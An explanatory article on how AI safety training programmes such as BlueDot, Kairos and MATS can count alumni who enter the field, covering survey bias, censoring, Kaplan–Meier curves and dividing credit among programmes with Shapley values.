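Pooling several years of placements, or comparing courses, requires a single rule for what counts as full-time work in AI safety. Otherwise "placed" can mean a permanent research job in one report and a few hours a week with a mentor in another. When Coefficient Giving invited proposals from programmes that help people into high-impact careers, it found that applicants monitored their outcomes in very different ways.

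To count alumni properly, the organiser defines the outcome, sets a date at which to measure it, looks everyone up, surveys them, and then deals with the cases where the lookup and survey disagree or both turn up nothing.

### Deciding which work counts

Borderline cases cause most of the difficulty, so it helps to decide how to count them before looking anyone up. This is one reasonable set of rules, though another organiser might decide some cases differently.

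| Person | Where to count them |
|---|---|
| Researcher at a non-profit that tests AI models | Full-time work |
| Operations manager at the same non-profit | Full-time work |
| Independent researcher living on a grant | Full-time work, while the grant lasts |
| Civil servant who spends three days a week on AI rules | Full-time work, if the threshold is half a working week |
| Engineer who makes models more capable at an AI company | Separate row |
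| Fellow on a four-month research programme | Separate row |
| PhD student writing a thesis on AI safety | Separate row |
| Volunteer who runs a reading group | Serious engagement |

The separate rows let readers apply their own rule for who counts. Suppose that of 100 completers, eight have permanent jobs in the field, three do independent research on grants, four are on short fellowships and five are doing PhDs. The rate is 11% under the table's rules, 8% if only permanent jobs count and 20% if all four groups count.

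An employer's name often isn't enough to tell whether an alum works full-time on AI safety. ML4Good, which runs eight-day residential bootcamps, lists MATS among the organisations where its alumni have gone on to roles. MATS has staff but also takes on research fellows for a few months, and the list could refer to either. Similarly, an AI company employs both salespeople and safety researchers.

Some benefits of a programme don't fit any definition of a job. One former fellow told MATS in an alumni survey that they were now "much more 'in the alignment world'", meaning they knew more people and heard about more opportunities. An organiser can report answers like this, but they don't belong in the count.

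The count also needs a date, and every entry should describe the person's status on that date, even if the search takes weeks. If ten alumni take jobs in the field over two years and three of them have left by the count date, ten have entered the field but only seven are working in it. An organiser who records when each job began and ended can report both numbers. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which introduces a dataset of more than 600 alumni of research fellowships, lists the share still in the field after one, two or three years as a question for others to answer.

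### Searching public profiles

Staff should start the search from the full list of people who began the course. If they start from the alumni they remember, they will mostly find the successful ones. For each person, they can check LinkedIn, personal websites, employers' staff pages and published papers. They can then note the job and the source, and enter "in the field", "not in the field" or "can't tell". They need "can't tell" because someone with no public profile may still have a job in AI safety.

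Searches miss people who started a job last month and haven't updated their profile, people in national security who don't describe their work, and people whose job title is just "software engineer". They can also wrongly count someone whose profile still lists a fellowship that ended a year ago, someone who has the same name as an alum, or an "AI governance lead" at a bank who mostly does compliance paperwork.

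Even a low rate of wrong inclusions can put many wrong names on the list, because far more alumni are outside the field than in it. Suppose a course has 1,000 alumni, of whom 100 work in AI safety. The search finds 70 of them and wrongly includes 45 of the other 900, an error rate of 5%. The organiser reports 115 people, or 11.5%, which is fairly close to the true 10%, but 39% of the names are wrong. If the search had wrongly included 30 people instead, they would have offset the 30 it missed, and the errors would not have shown in the total.

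If the organiser knows both error rates, there is a standard correction:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (11.5% − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%) = 10%. The organiser can estimate the error rates from alumni whose jobs are known for certain, and asking alumni directly is the easiest way to find out.

### Surveying alumni when many don't reply

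A survey should ask for the person's employer, job title, weekly hours and start date, because respondents asked "Do you work in AI safety?" will each apply their own definition. People who dropped out should get the survey too, since they are part of the intake and some of them may be working in the field.

People with good news are more likely to reply to a survey. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses 123 replies to a survey that MATS sent its former fellows in 2025, and describes the respondents as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. This is non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer differ from those who don't. Collecting more replies reduces this bias only if they come from the less engaged or less successful alumni who were underrepresented.

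The organiser can at least work out how wrong the result could be. In AIS Collab Germany's winter round, the quarter of respondents who planned a career in AI safety amounts to four or five of the 18 who replied. If it was five, the share among all 63 starters lies between these limits:

lowest = 5 ÷ 63 = 8%

highest = (5 + 45) ÷ 63 = 79%

The lower limit is the share if none of the 45 people who didn't answer had such plans, and the upper limit is the share if all of them did. In the summer round, 60 people started, eight replied, and about two of those eight reported such plans, so the limits are 3% and 90%.

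It is implausible that 79% of the winter starters wanted a career in AI safety. People who skip a course's last survey are probably less keen than those who fill it in, and if they are no keener, the share is at most 28% (5 ÷ 18). Assuming they are no keener is reasonable at the end of a course but less so two years later, when people with demanding jobs in the field may be the ones who ignore the email.

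Following up some of the non-responders is a better way to narrow the range. The German organisers couldn't have followed up individuals, because their survey was anonymous. With a named survey, they could have picked 15 of the 45 at random and telephoned them. Suppose 12 had answered and two had career plans. Depending on the three who didn't answer, between two and five of the 15 would have career plans, which scales up to between six and 15 of the 45. Adding the original five gives 11 to 20 of the 63 starters, or 17% to 32%. This range is much narrower than 8% to 79%, although chance would widen it because 15 is a small sample.

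Sending everyone another reminder would probably achieve less for the same effort, because the next few replies would again come from the keener people. It also helps to ask for permission to follow up when people accept their place, while they still have a reason to answer.

AIS Collab Germany recommends a follow-up survey three months after the course. That is early for counting jobs, but about right for finding out who has applied to a research programme.

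### Reconciling the two sources

Profile searches cover nearly everyone but make mistakes, and surveys are more accurate but miss most people. An organiser can combine them by using the survey to check the search. Suppose a course has 100 alumni:

| Result of profile search | Alumni | Answered the survey | Confirmed full-time work |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the field | 20 | 12 | 11 |
| Not in the field, or can't tell | 80 | 16 | 2 |
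| Total | 100 | 28 | 13 |

The search alone gives a rate of 20%. The survey alone gives 46% (13 ÷ 28), which is far too high because 60% of the people who looked successful replied, compared with 20% of the others. To correct for this, the organiser applies each row's survey result to everyone in that row:

20 × (11 ÷ 12) + 80 × (2 ÷ 16) = 18 + 10 = 28 people, or 28%

This estimate is right only if the people in each row who replied resemble those who didn't. The second row's estimate is also imprecise, because it is based on replies from 16 of 80 people, only two of whom were in the field. By Wilson's interval, between about three and 29 people in that row could be in the field. The organiser would do well to spend any remaining time telephoning people in that row.

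In its 2026 impact assessment, ML4Good also extrapolated from alumni who answered its survey to those who didn't. It had chosen its outcome measures before sending the survey. Readers of any such assessment should check what the organiser knew about the people who didn't answer. In the example above, applying the respondents' rate to all alumni would still give 46%, so it wouldn't correct for differences between those who answered and those who didn't.

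Whatever the method, a final report should list separately the alumni whose work the organiser confirmed, those counted only from a profile, those known to be doing something else, and those whose work is unknown. The unknowns should stay in the denominator. If 11 alumni are in the field, 49 are not and 40 can't be found, the rate is between 11% and 51%. Dropping the 40 gives 18%, which looks precise but assumes that the missing people entered the field at the same rate as the rest.

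### BlueDot's count for its 2022 course

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* covers a round that received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Staff judged from each person's application form (CV or LinkedIn profile, stated experience and career plans) that 18 people were already working on AI safety. They later searched for everyone's LinkedIn page, website and blog posts, and surveyed alumni in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were by then working roughly full-time on AI safety.

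The study has two strengths. It has a baseline, and without one, all 123 would have seemed to result from the course. It also calculates the rate over everyone who received an offer, so the result doesn't depend on who answered the survey.

The published rate is 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. This may be a mistake, or staff may have left a few people out of the calculation, since 123 is 37% of 332.

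More importantly, BlueDot Impact describes the 123 as "graduates" and the 342 as "participants", although the 342 are people who received offers. BlueDot has no reliable attendance records for that year, so nobody knows how many of the 342 started or finished the course. If 73% had turned up, as in Germany's summer round, about 250 people would have started. The rate among starters would then be 49% if all 123 had attended. If some of the 123 never came to a meeting, the rate would be lower, and the headline figure would include people the course never taught. Offers are a good denominator because they fix the group before anyone can drop out, but the resulting rate is for people offered a place.

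BlueDot reports the change from 18 to 123 as 105 more people in the field. That equals the number of newcomers only if all 18 were still there two years later. BlueDot evidently assumed so, because it goes on to divide the 105 into 20 people who had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied and 85 who had. Its figures imply this table:

| When they applied | In the field by 2024 | Not in the field by 2024 | Total |
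|---|---|---|---|
| Already working on AI safety | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Not yet working on AI safety | 105 | 219 | 324 |
| Total | 123 | 219 | 342 |

The second row is the most useful for judging progression. Of the 324 people who weren't yet working on AI safety, 32% were doing so two years later. If four of the original 18 had left, there would have been 109 newcomers and the rate would be 34%, so assuming that all 18 stayed makes little difference here. It would matter far more for an advanced programme in which half the intake already worked in the field.

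The two counts may also not measure the same thing. Staff took the baseline mainly from an application form, but for the later count they searched much more widely and looked for signs of "AI safety-motivated work". They could have missed someone who was writing research posts in January 2022 but didn't mention them on the form, and then counted that person later as a newcomer. If the wider search had found 30 people at the start instead of 18, the newcomers would number 93 out of 312, or 30%. BlueDot could check this fairly easily, because LinkedIn profiles usually include start dates for past jobs.

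BlueDot doesn't give the survey's response rate, the number of people it counted from profiles alone, the number it couldn't trace or its rule for borderline jobs. If staff failed to trace 40 people and counted them as outside the field, the true share could be as high as 48% (163 ÷ 342). If the search wrongly included 5% of the people outside the field, around a dozen of the 123 don't belong there. The first error would make the count too low and the second would make it too high, and outsiders can't tell which is larger. Still, the errors would have to be very large to overturn the finding that many more of these people were working on AI safety in 2024 than when they applied.

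The course cost about £440 per student. If "student" means everyone with an offer, the total was about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105. That is a very low cost per career, but it doesn't adjust for people who would have entered the field anyway.

### The 25% claim and the count of 80

BlueDot Impact claims that 25% of its graduates land impactful roles within six months, and Kairos counts around 80 people in full-time roles. Neither organization gives enough detail to compare its figure with the 2022 study.

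| | 2022 course | 25% claim | Kairos's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | "Impactful roles", with no definition | Full-time role at an organisation that meets a "relatively high bar" |
| Result | 123 people | 25% | About 80 people |
| Denominator | 342 people offered a place | Graduates, number not given | Not given |
| Time allowed | About two years | Six months after completion | Any time up to the count in 2026 |
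| Already in the field | 18 | Not given | Not given |
| Method | Web search and survey | Not given | Automated search, then manual checks |

The 25% could mean that BlueDot's graduates now move faster than the 2022 group, which took about two years to reach 36%. But an "impactful role" might include a part-time fellowship or a job in biosecurity, which BlueDot also teaches, and the 25% might describe only people who answered a survey. If 1,000 people complete a course, 200 reply and 50 of those report an impactful role, the rate is 25% of respondents but could be as low as 5% of graduates.

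BlueDot Impact's other published totals are a further reason for caution. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni is 2,500 people. BlueDot thinks a "few thousand" people are working to make AI go well, and if that means 3,000 or 4,000, those alumni would be most of the field. The 25% may cover only recent intakes, or many alumni may never have completed a course and so aren't graduates. The most likely explanation is that "impactful roles" includes much more than full-time work on AI safety.

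To make the claim comparable with its earlier study, BlueDot would need to publish the list of roles that qualify, the courses and intakes included, the number of people who completed them, and how many already held such a role. It would also need to explain how it learned about people's jobs and how it treated people it couldn't trace. BlueDot should also give the number of offers, since the 2022 rate is a share of offers. If half the people offered a place complete the course and the others never take such roles, 25% of graduates is 12.5% of offers.

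Kairos is more open about its method. It went through the records of all its past programmes and had an AI agent search for people now in full-time AI safety roles. It then checked by hand whether the agent was right about each person and whether the employer was what Kairos considers a mission-aligned organisation in AI safety or policy.

Checking every name the agent found removes people included by mistake, but it can't recover people the agent missed. In the earlier example of 1,000 alumni, the manual checks would remove all 45 wrong names and leave 70 of the 100 people who work in the field. Kairos calls its estimate conservative, and it is probably right. It could estimate the shortfall by checking a random sample of the people the agent rejected, though the sample would have to be large. In the example, 30 of the 885 rejected people would be in the field, so a check of 100 would find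 only about three.

The bigger gap is the total number of participants. If 1,000 different people had been through Kairos's programmes, 80 would be 8%, and if 2,000 had, it would be 4%. Kairos expects to accept well over 500 people in the latest round of its research programme alone, so the total may be large, but it has also taken over programmes that other people started, and it isn't clear how far back its records go. A useful breakdown would give, for each programme, the number of different participants, the number already in full-time AI safety work when they joined, and the number in such work on a stated date. Leaders of student groups and people who attend a weekend workshop have very different starting points, so a combined rate wouldn't describe either group well.

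Even with all these numbers, Kairos's rate might be lower than BlueDot's only because Kairos is stricter about which employers count. To measure this effect, each organisation could classify the same 50 alumni by its own rule. If BlueDot counted 20 of them and Kairos 14, readers could roughly estimate how much of any gap comes from the definitions.

Kairos is also building a database called Talent Commons, where organisations would share information about participants and job applicants with their consent. Kairos hopes the database could eventually track the impact of programmes like its own. People will be able to see and add to their own entries, and to opt out at any time. Letting people see and add to their entries should reduce errors from outdated profiles and mistaken identity. An organiser who uses the database to count alumni in full-time work would have to keep those who opt out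 in the denominator as unknowns, especially if people who leave the field are the most likely to opt out.

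## Allowing for the years between course and career

Some alumni who work outside AI safety on the count date will move into it later, so a recent intake usually looks worse than an old one. Suppose 5% of a course's participants find full-time work in the field in the first year after they start, another 3% in the second year and another 2% in the third. An intake that started one year ago has a conversion rate of 5%, and one that started three years ago has a rate of 10%, even though both follow the same pattern. A funder comparing the two rates might conclude that the course had got worse.

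Statisticians call this gap in the data censoring. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) uses the term both for people who haven't reached the outcome when a study closes and for people researchers lose touch with earlier. In both cases, researchers know only that the person hadn't reached the outcome by a certain date.

In its review of 2018, the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours scored each career change for the extra good it expected to result, then divided the points by the hours its advisers had spent. People advised in 2014–2016 had produced 1.0 points an hour, those advised between June and December 2017 had produced 0.7, and those advised in 2018 had produced 0.3. The charity thought the main reason for the decline was that its most valuable kind of career change took an average of 1.2 years to appear in its records, and sometimes more than three. When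 it compared groups after equal lengths of time, which it could do only from summer 2017 onwards, it saw no clear trend. The 1.2-year average was probably too low, because it left out changes that hadn't happened yet.

Counting conversions by the year they happen is no better. 80,000 Hours recorded ten of these most valuable changes in 2018, up from two in 2017, but attributed them mainly to its work in earlier years.

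### Fixed windows

The simplest remedy is to measure every intake over the same length of time. The organiser calculates the share of people who converted within 6, 12 and 24 months of starting, and leaves a cell blank if the intake started too recently. The table applies this to three intakes of the invented course, assuming that 2% convert in the first six months.

| Intake | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months | Within 36 months | Total to date |
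|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, three years ago | 2% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| 400 people, two years ago | 2% | 5% | 8% | too early | 8% |
| 800 people, one year ago | 2% | 5% | too early | too early | 5% |

Every column except the last correctly shows that the intakes are alike.

A measure of progression needs to state when its follow-up period starts. BlueDot's 25% covers the six months after people complete a course, so someone on a three-month course has nine months from the first meeting. Counting from the day the course starts is safer because that date is the same for everyone, including people who drop out.

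When new groups start every month, organisers also need to exclude recent starters who have already found jobs. Suppose 100 people started more than six months ago and ten of them found work within six months, so the six-month rate is 10%. Another 100 started three months ago, and five of them already have jobs. If the organiser counts those five but leaves out their 95 classmates because it is too soon to judge them, the rate rises to 14% (15 ÷ 105).

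A time window can also be almost meaningless if the denominator includes only people who found a position. The Heller School's *Social Impact MBA* page reports that 99.4% of 2021–22 graduates with a job, fellowship, internship or place in further education got it within six months. That figure would be the same if half the class had found nothing. Generation, a charity that trains unemployed people for work, uses a more useful format in *Our impact*. It reports that 73% of its graduates had jobs at three months and 83% within six, and it also follows alumni two to five years after the course.

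### The Kaplan–Meier curve

Fixed windows waste information: a 24-month rate leaves out someone who started 18 months ago, although the organiser knows what happened to her in those 18 months. A Kaplan–Meier curve includes them. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier described the method in 1958, and medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive. Here, "surviving" means not yet having found full-time work in AI safety.

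For each interval, the organiser needs the number of people who convert (d) and the number still under observation who hadn't converted when the interval began (n). Then:

share not yet converted = previous share not yet converted × (1 − d ÷ n)

The converted share is 100% minus the result. For the three invented intakes, the calculation goes like this:

| Year after starting | n | d | 1 − d ÷ n | Not yet converted by end of year | Converted by end of year |
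|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 70 | 0.950 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 570 | 18 | 0.968 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 184 | 4 | 0.978 | 90% | 10% |

After the first year, 1,330 people haven't converted. Of these, 760 belong to the newest intake and have no second year to observe yet, so the second-year rate is calculated from the other 570. A year later, the remaining 368 people from the intake of 400 are left out for the same reason. The curve ends at 10%, the correct three-year rate, whereas dividing all conversions by all participants gives 6.6% (92 ÷ 1,400). With exact dates, the organiser would recalculate at each conversion instead of once a year.

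The end of the curve is much less certain than the beginning. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, give the usual formula for its variance, in which S is the share not yet converted:

variance = S² × the sum of d ÷ (n × (n − d)) over the intervals so far

This gives 95% intervals of about 3.9% to 6.1% after one year and 7.4% to 12.6% after three years. More than half of the variance at three years comes from the last row, which has only four conversions.

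The method counts only the first time a person reaches the outcome, so someone who enters the field and leaves after six months still counts as converted. It also assumes that people who joined early and late have the same chance of converting. If the newest intake converts faster than the other two, the combined curve won't describe any of the three, and the organiser should draw a separate curve for each.

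### Students and people who lose touch

A participant who is still at university hasn't converted but may do so later, so she should stay in n. So should a participant who took a job at a bank, since he might change his mind. Censoring the student when she starts her degree would be a mistake, because the method assumes that censored people are as likely to convert as those still under observation. A full-time student is less likely to convert this year, and perhaps more likely to in the year she graduates.

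Students can still make a course look slow. Suppose an intake of 100 has 60 undergraduates with two years left and 40 professionals. Within a year, four of the professionals and none of the undergraduates find work in the field, so the rate is 4% overall and 10% among professionals. If the next intake has 30 undergraduates and 70 professionals, and the rate for each group stays the same, the overall rate rises to 7%. Organisers should therefore calculate separate rates for students and professionals, and could add one for students that starts at graduation. They can also report how many people are still studying at each window. The McCourt School's *Employment Outcomes* page similarly has a separate category for the 3% of 2024 graduates who were seeking further education.

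People who lose touch stay in the calculation until the last date on which staff knew their employment status. Suppose staff lose touch with 46 of the 184 people under observation at the start of the third year, and three of the remaining 138 convert. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is still 10%, because 3 ÷ 138 is the same rate as 4 ÷ 184, but it is right only if the missing people convert as often as the others. The three-year rate would be 9.5% if none of the 46 had converted and 32.5% if all of them had. Clark and colleagues note that losing a few people causes very little bias, so tracing 30 of the 46 would improve the estimate more than using a more complicated formula.

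Updating records only for out-of-touch participants who report a new job can also distort the curve. Suppose staff lose touch with 20 people in month eight, and a year later one of them writes to say she has a new job. If staff add her conversion but leave the other 19 censored at month eight, such updates can only raise the rate. Staff should either look up all 20 again or leave her censored at month eight too.

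### Kairos's five to nine months

When Kairos started, it estimated that the best people in its programmes would take about one to three years to have an impact. In 2026 it revised this to about five to nine months for the most promising participants. It thinks the main reason is that people feel much more urgency to start working on the problem directly. More of them are dropping out of university to do so, or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries to learn the skills quickly.

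The estimate is one reason Kairos is expanding its support for university groups. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* had advised organisers to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute meaningfully within two to three years. If keen undergraduates can contribute within months, organisers have much less reason to pass over them.

Kairos bases the revised figure on people it has identified as especially promising, perhaps the top 10% in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, so the figure doesn't describe a typical participant. Kairos doesn't specify when it identifies these people. If staff update their opinions as careers develop, someone who finds a job in six months is more likely to end up in the top group, which would make that group's progress look faster. Kairos also doesn't define "impact". If leaving a job to study AI safety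 counts, the measured time may end well before the person has full-time work in the field.

Another possible explanation is that the slow conversions from recent intakes haven't happened yet. The three invented intakes show how this works:

| Intake | Converted in year 1 | Converted in year 2 | Converted in year 3 | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people, three years ago | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 |
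| 400 people, two years ago | 20 | 12 | not yet | 32 |
| 800 people, one year ago | 40 | not yet | not yet | 40 |
| All | 70 | 18 | 4 | 92 |

Of the 92 conversions so far, 70 (76%) happened within a year. The true share is 50%, counting everyone who converts within three years. If conversions happen halfway through each year on average, the average delay appears to be about nine months when it is really about 14, even though nobody in the example has become faster.

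Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how long an infection takes to cause symptoms. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) explains that people infected just before the cut-off date appear in the data only if their symptoms developed quickly, and that in a growing outbreak most cases are recent. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) calls the loss of the slower cases right truncation. It differs from censoring because the slower cases are missing from the data altogether. Career data are truncated in the same way when they come from a list of successful alumni rather than a list of everyone who started.

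Kairos's programmes have grown quickly and its own intakes are recent, and both make the bias large. SPAR had places for over 150 people in an earlier round and expects to accept well over 500 in the latest. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) gives December 2024 and February 2025 as the planned dates of the organisation's first rounds, so none of its own intakes was two years old when it published the new estimate. Participants from those rounds who will take three years to move into full-time work can't yet be counted. SPAR ran several rounds before Kairos took it over, and these could supply longer histories, but they were probably smaller.

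Growth can also explain why staff notice more people moving quickly into full-time work. In the invented course, the number who do so within a year doubles with each intake, from 10 to 20 to 40, while the rate stays at 5%.

However, undercounting slow conversions doesn't explain why some people converted in five to nine months. If nearly all of Kairos's best participants had needed at least a year, hardly any would have converted that quickly, however fast the programmes grew. So either some people did speed up, or the original estimate was too long for the fastest participants. That estimate was partly a forecast, since Kairos had only just started. The changes in behaviour that Kairos describes, such as leaving university early, make some real acceleration plausible. But growth probably explains some of the apparent fall, and the published figures aren't enough to estimate how much.

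To separate the two explanations, Kairos would need the start date of everyone it marked as promising, the date it marked them, and the date of any conversion. It could then compare the share of each intake that had converted at 6 and 12 months, keeping people who hadn't converted in the denominator. If people are moving faster, the 12-month share should rise, perhaps from 5% of the intake of 400 to 8% of the intake of 800, but if growth is the whole explanation, it should stay near 5%. Charniga and colleagues likewise recommend following people forward from the starting event. They also warn that their preferred correction method performs poorly when growth is very rapid and delays are long, so Kairos couldn't rely on statistics alone to fill in the missing years.

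The numbers might still be too small to settle the question. The top 10% is 15 people in a 150-person round and 50 in a 500-person round. If three of the 15 converted within six months and 20 of the 50 did, the rate would have doubled from 20% to 40%, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance. Kairos could pool several rounds from each period. It would also need the 24-month rates, because a higher 12-month rate could mean that more people convert or that the same people convert sooner.

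### When the field grows

A real rise in the 12-month rate could also come from the job market. When funders give more money to AI safety organisations, those organisations create jobs, and alumni from every cohort can apply. Kairos grew from 3 to 12 people during 2026 and aimed for 18 by the end of the year.

Suppose new funding doubles everyone's chance of finding work in the latest year, while the invented course stays the same:

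| Intake | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years old | 5% | 3% | 4% | 12% |
| Two years old | 5% | 6% | not yet | 11% |
| One year old | 10% | not yet | not yet | 10% |

The 12-month rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but this is not good evidence that the course has improved, because the older intakes' rates also doubled in the latest year. They rose from 3% to 6% in the second year after starting and from 2% to 4% in the third, and no recent improvement to the course could have helped people who took it years ago. If only the newest intake had improved, a better course or keener participants would be a more likely explanation.

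New jobs won't help every intake equally. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, a small analysis of 69 openings, found that only 11 stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum among those was four. Growth in jobs that require several years' experience would help older intakes first and could leave the 12-month rate for students almost unchanged. Employers' needs also change. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest shortage was now of generalists, people who can run projects and organisations, rather than researchers. If so, a course for future researchers might place fewer people than before even if its teaching is just as good.

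Conversion can also fall while the field is growing. If 400 alumni are looking for work and there are 40 suitable jobs that year, at most 10% can get one. If jobs rise to 60 and job seekers to 1,200, at most 5% can. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes skilled candidates who give up and find work in other fields because they need a job. An organiser should therefore record roughly how many entry-level jobs organisations advertised each year and, where possible, compare each intake with other courses' intakes from the same year.

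### When the course has changed

Long follow-up also means that the course may have changed by the time the results arrive. BlueDot's count of its 2022 participants covers people offered places on a course that lasted months. It can't show how well a five-day version with a separate project course works, even if the two share a name and some readings.

Organisers should label each intake with the version of the course it took and pool only intakes whose versions were much the same. A new reading in week three probably doesn't make a new version, but halving the discussion time or changing the admission criteria does. If a course changes substantially every year, organisers will never have a three-year conversion rate for its current version.

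Until later results arrive, the organiser has to rely on attendance, projects and the six-month rate. They can use older intakes to check whether these are useful guides. If the intakes with the highest six-month rates also had the highest 24-month rates, the six-month rate for a new version is worth taking seriously, though changing the course can change how the two rates are related. 80,000 Hours thought the share of people making mid-sized career changes within six months of its advice might have fallen by about 24% in 2018. It still saw a good chance that the long-term rate would be higher, because its advisers had spent more time on people who might make bigger changes over several years.

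## Dividing credit for a career among several programmes

The longer an organiser follows alumni, the more programmes each one is likely to have passed through. Hannah, an invented student, goes to a student group's opening dinner in October 2022. She takes an online course in spring 2024, attends a weekend workshop in August 2025, begins a research fellowship in January 2026 and starts a full-time job in AI safety that June. All four organisers look her up and count the job in their totals.

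Each total is correct, but a funder who supports all four programmes and adds up their reports will count the same career four times. Real totals can overlap in the same way. BlueDot found 123 people from its 2022 course working in the field, and Kairos found around 80 from its programmes. Together that could be between 123 and about 203 different people. The two organisations could find the number by matching names, but they would still need a rule for dividing credit for anyone on both lists.

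### First touch, last touch and equal shares

The simplest rules need only the dates. First touch gives the student group all the credit for Hannah's career, and last touch gives it all to the fellowship. Equal shares gives each of the four programmes 25%.

First touch depends on where the records begin, so a podcast that Hannah heard in 2021 would get no credit. Each rule also rewards behaviour that a funder may not want. First touch rewards a group for collecting as many names as it can in freshers' week, and last touch rewards a fellowship for admitting people who are about to get a job anyway. Equal shares rewards any contact, however brief. If Hannah had also watched a one-hour webinar, its organiser would get 20% and the other four programmes would each drop from 25% to 20%.

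### Asking the person

Hannah could divide the credit herself. She might give the workshop 50%, the fellowship 30% and the course 20%, and give the student group nothing because she has forgotten the dinner.

In 2020 Open Phil (now Coefficient Giving) asked 217 people how they had come to work on, or take an interest in, improving the long-term future. An open-ended question first asked them what had most increased the good they could expect to do, and they picked the four most important factors. Later, Open Phil showed them a list of 34 organisations, pieces of writing and meeting places, asked how much each had helped, and had them pick the top three.

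The two approaches gave different rankings. Local groups, including student groups, came first or tied for first when people answered without a list, but fourth or seventh when they were given one. Open Phil rose from 13th or 15th without the list to first or second with it. It advises readers to mostly ignore its own position, since it ran the survey, knew who wrote each answer and had funded other items on the list. Its staff closely checked the answers of 50 people and found that about 20% contradicted themselves by passing over one of their earlier top factors for something they hadn't chosen before.

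A list may remind people of influences they had forgotten, but it may also lead them to answer an easier question, such as whether they like the organisation. Open Phil couldn't tell which set of answers was more accurate and recommended giving its measures about equal weight. A course that asks its alumni "How much did our course help you?" is using a one-item list, so it should ask an open question first and publish both results.

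Turning answers into credit takes further judgement. Open Phil gave 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot". On that scale, ten people who answered "helped" count the same as three who answered "helped a lot". If "helped a lot" were worth 5 points, the ten would count twice as much as the three.

In the open answers, people also listed many factors that no programme could claim credit for, such as a supportive family or an open mind. Only about half of the factors listed had a clear link to effective altruism or its neighbouring communities. A rule that divides 100% of the credit for Hannah's career among four programmes gives none to her parents, her own effort or luck.

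### The counterfactual and the Shapley value

None of these rules asks what would have happened without a programme. To apply one that does, suppose that neither the student group nor the workshop changed Hannah's chances. A friend would have told her about the course anyway, and she had already applied for the fellowship when she went to the workshop. For people like her, the chance of a career in AI safety depends on the other two programmes:

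| | Without the fellowship | With the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Without the course | 5% | 15% |
| With the course | 10% | 40% |

The two programmes together raise the chance from 5% to 40%, a gain of 35 percentage points. To find the counterfactual effect of each, take it away and leave the other in place:

course: 40 − 15 = 25 points

fellowship: 40 − 10 = 30 points

The course alone adds 5 points and the fellowship alone adds 10, but doing both adds 35. Perhaps the course teaches people enough to choose a good research question, and the fellowship gives them time to answer it. Taking away either programme loses the extra 20 points, so both programmes count them, and their combined credit comes to 55 points, 20 more than the total gain.

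The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the joint gain among the programmes. Each programme's share is the amount it adds when the programmes are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order | Added by the course | Added by the fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Course, then fellowship | 10 − 5 = 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Fellowship, then course | 40 − 15 = 25 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
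| Average | 15 | 20 |

The averages add up to 35. With two programmes, each one's average is always its effect alone plus half of the joint gain, which here is 5 + 10 for the course and 10 + 10 for the fellowship.

Hannah did get a job, so her organisers may want to express credit as shares of one career instead of as points. Of 100 people like her who do both programmes, 40 get careers. If the programmes don't put anyone off, 5 of those 40 would have got careers without either programme. Dividing the points by 40 gives the last two rows below.

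| Rule | Student group | Course | Workshop | Fellowship | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First touch | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Last touch | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Her own account | 0% | 20% | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 0% | 63% | 0% | 75% | 138% |
| Shapley value | 0% | 38% | 0% | 50% | 88% |

Hannah gives the workshop half of the credit, but its calculated share is zero. She may have given it that much credit because she enjoyed it, or it may have helped her in a way that the assumed probabilities leave out. The missing 12% in the last row is the chance that she would have ended up in the field without any of the programmes.

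### The case for Shapley values

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) argues for the method because of its properties. The shares always add up to the total, programmes that contribute equally get equal credit, their order of arrival makes no difference, and a programme that never changes anything gets nothing. Mathematicians usually replace the condition about order with a requirement that credit for separate outcomes can be added together. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all these conditions.

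Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total effect. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either man had never lived, the world would still have calculus, so neither has any counterfactual impact, whereas the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Two nearly identical online courses could be in the same position. If either would raise a student's chance of working full-time in AI safety from 5% to 10%, and taking both adds nothing, the staff of each could truthfully report no effect, though closing both would lower that chance by 5 percentage points.

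Sempere mainly worries about how the rule affects people's choices. Two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly pay for a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each pay for a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they fund the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, because it would have failed without either donation. Each might prefer that to claiming 10, although the separate projects would do 20 units in total. The Shapley value gives each donor 7.5 units for the joint project, so both choose the separate ones.

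This example is weaker than it looks. A donor who expects the other to fund a separate project has no reason to put $1,000 into a joint project that will then fail. Counterfactual reasoning therefore allows both donors to settle on the worse option, but it doesn't cause them to.

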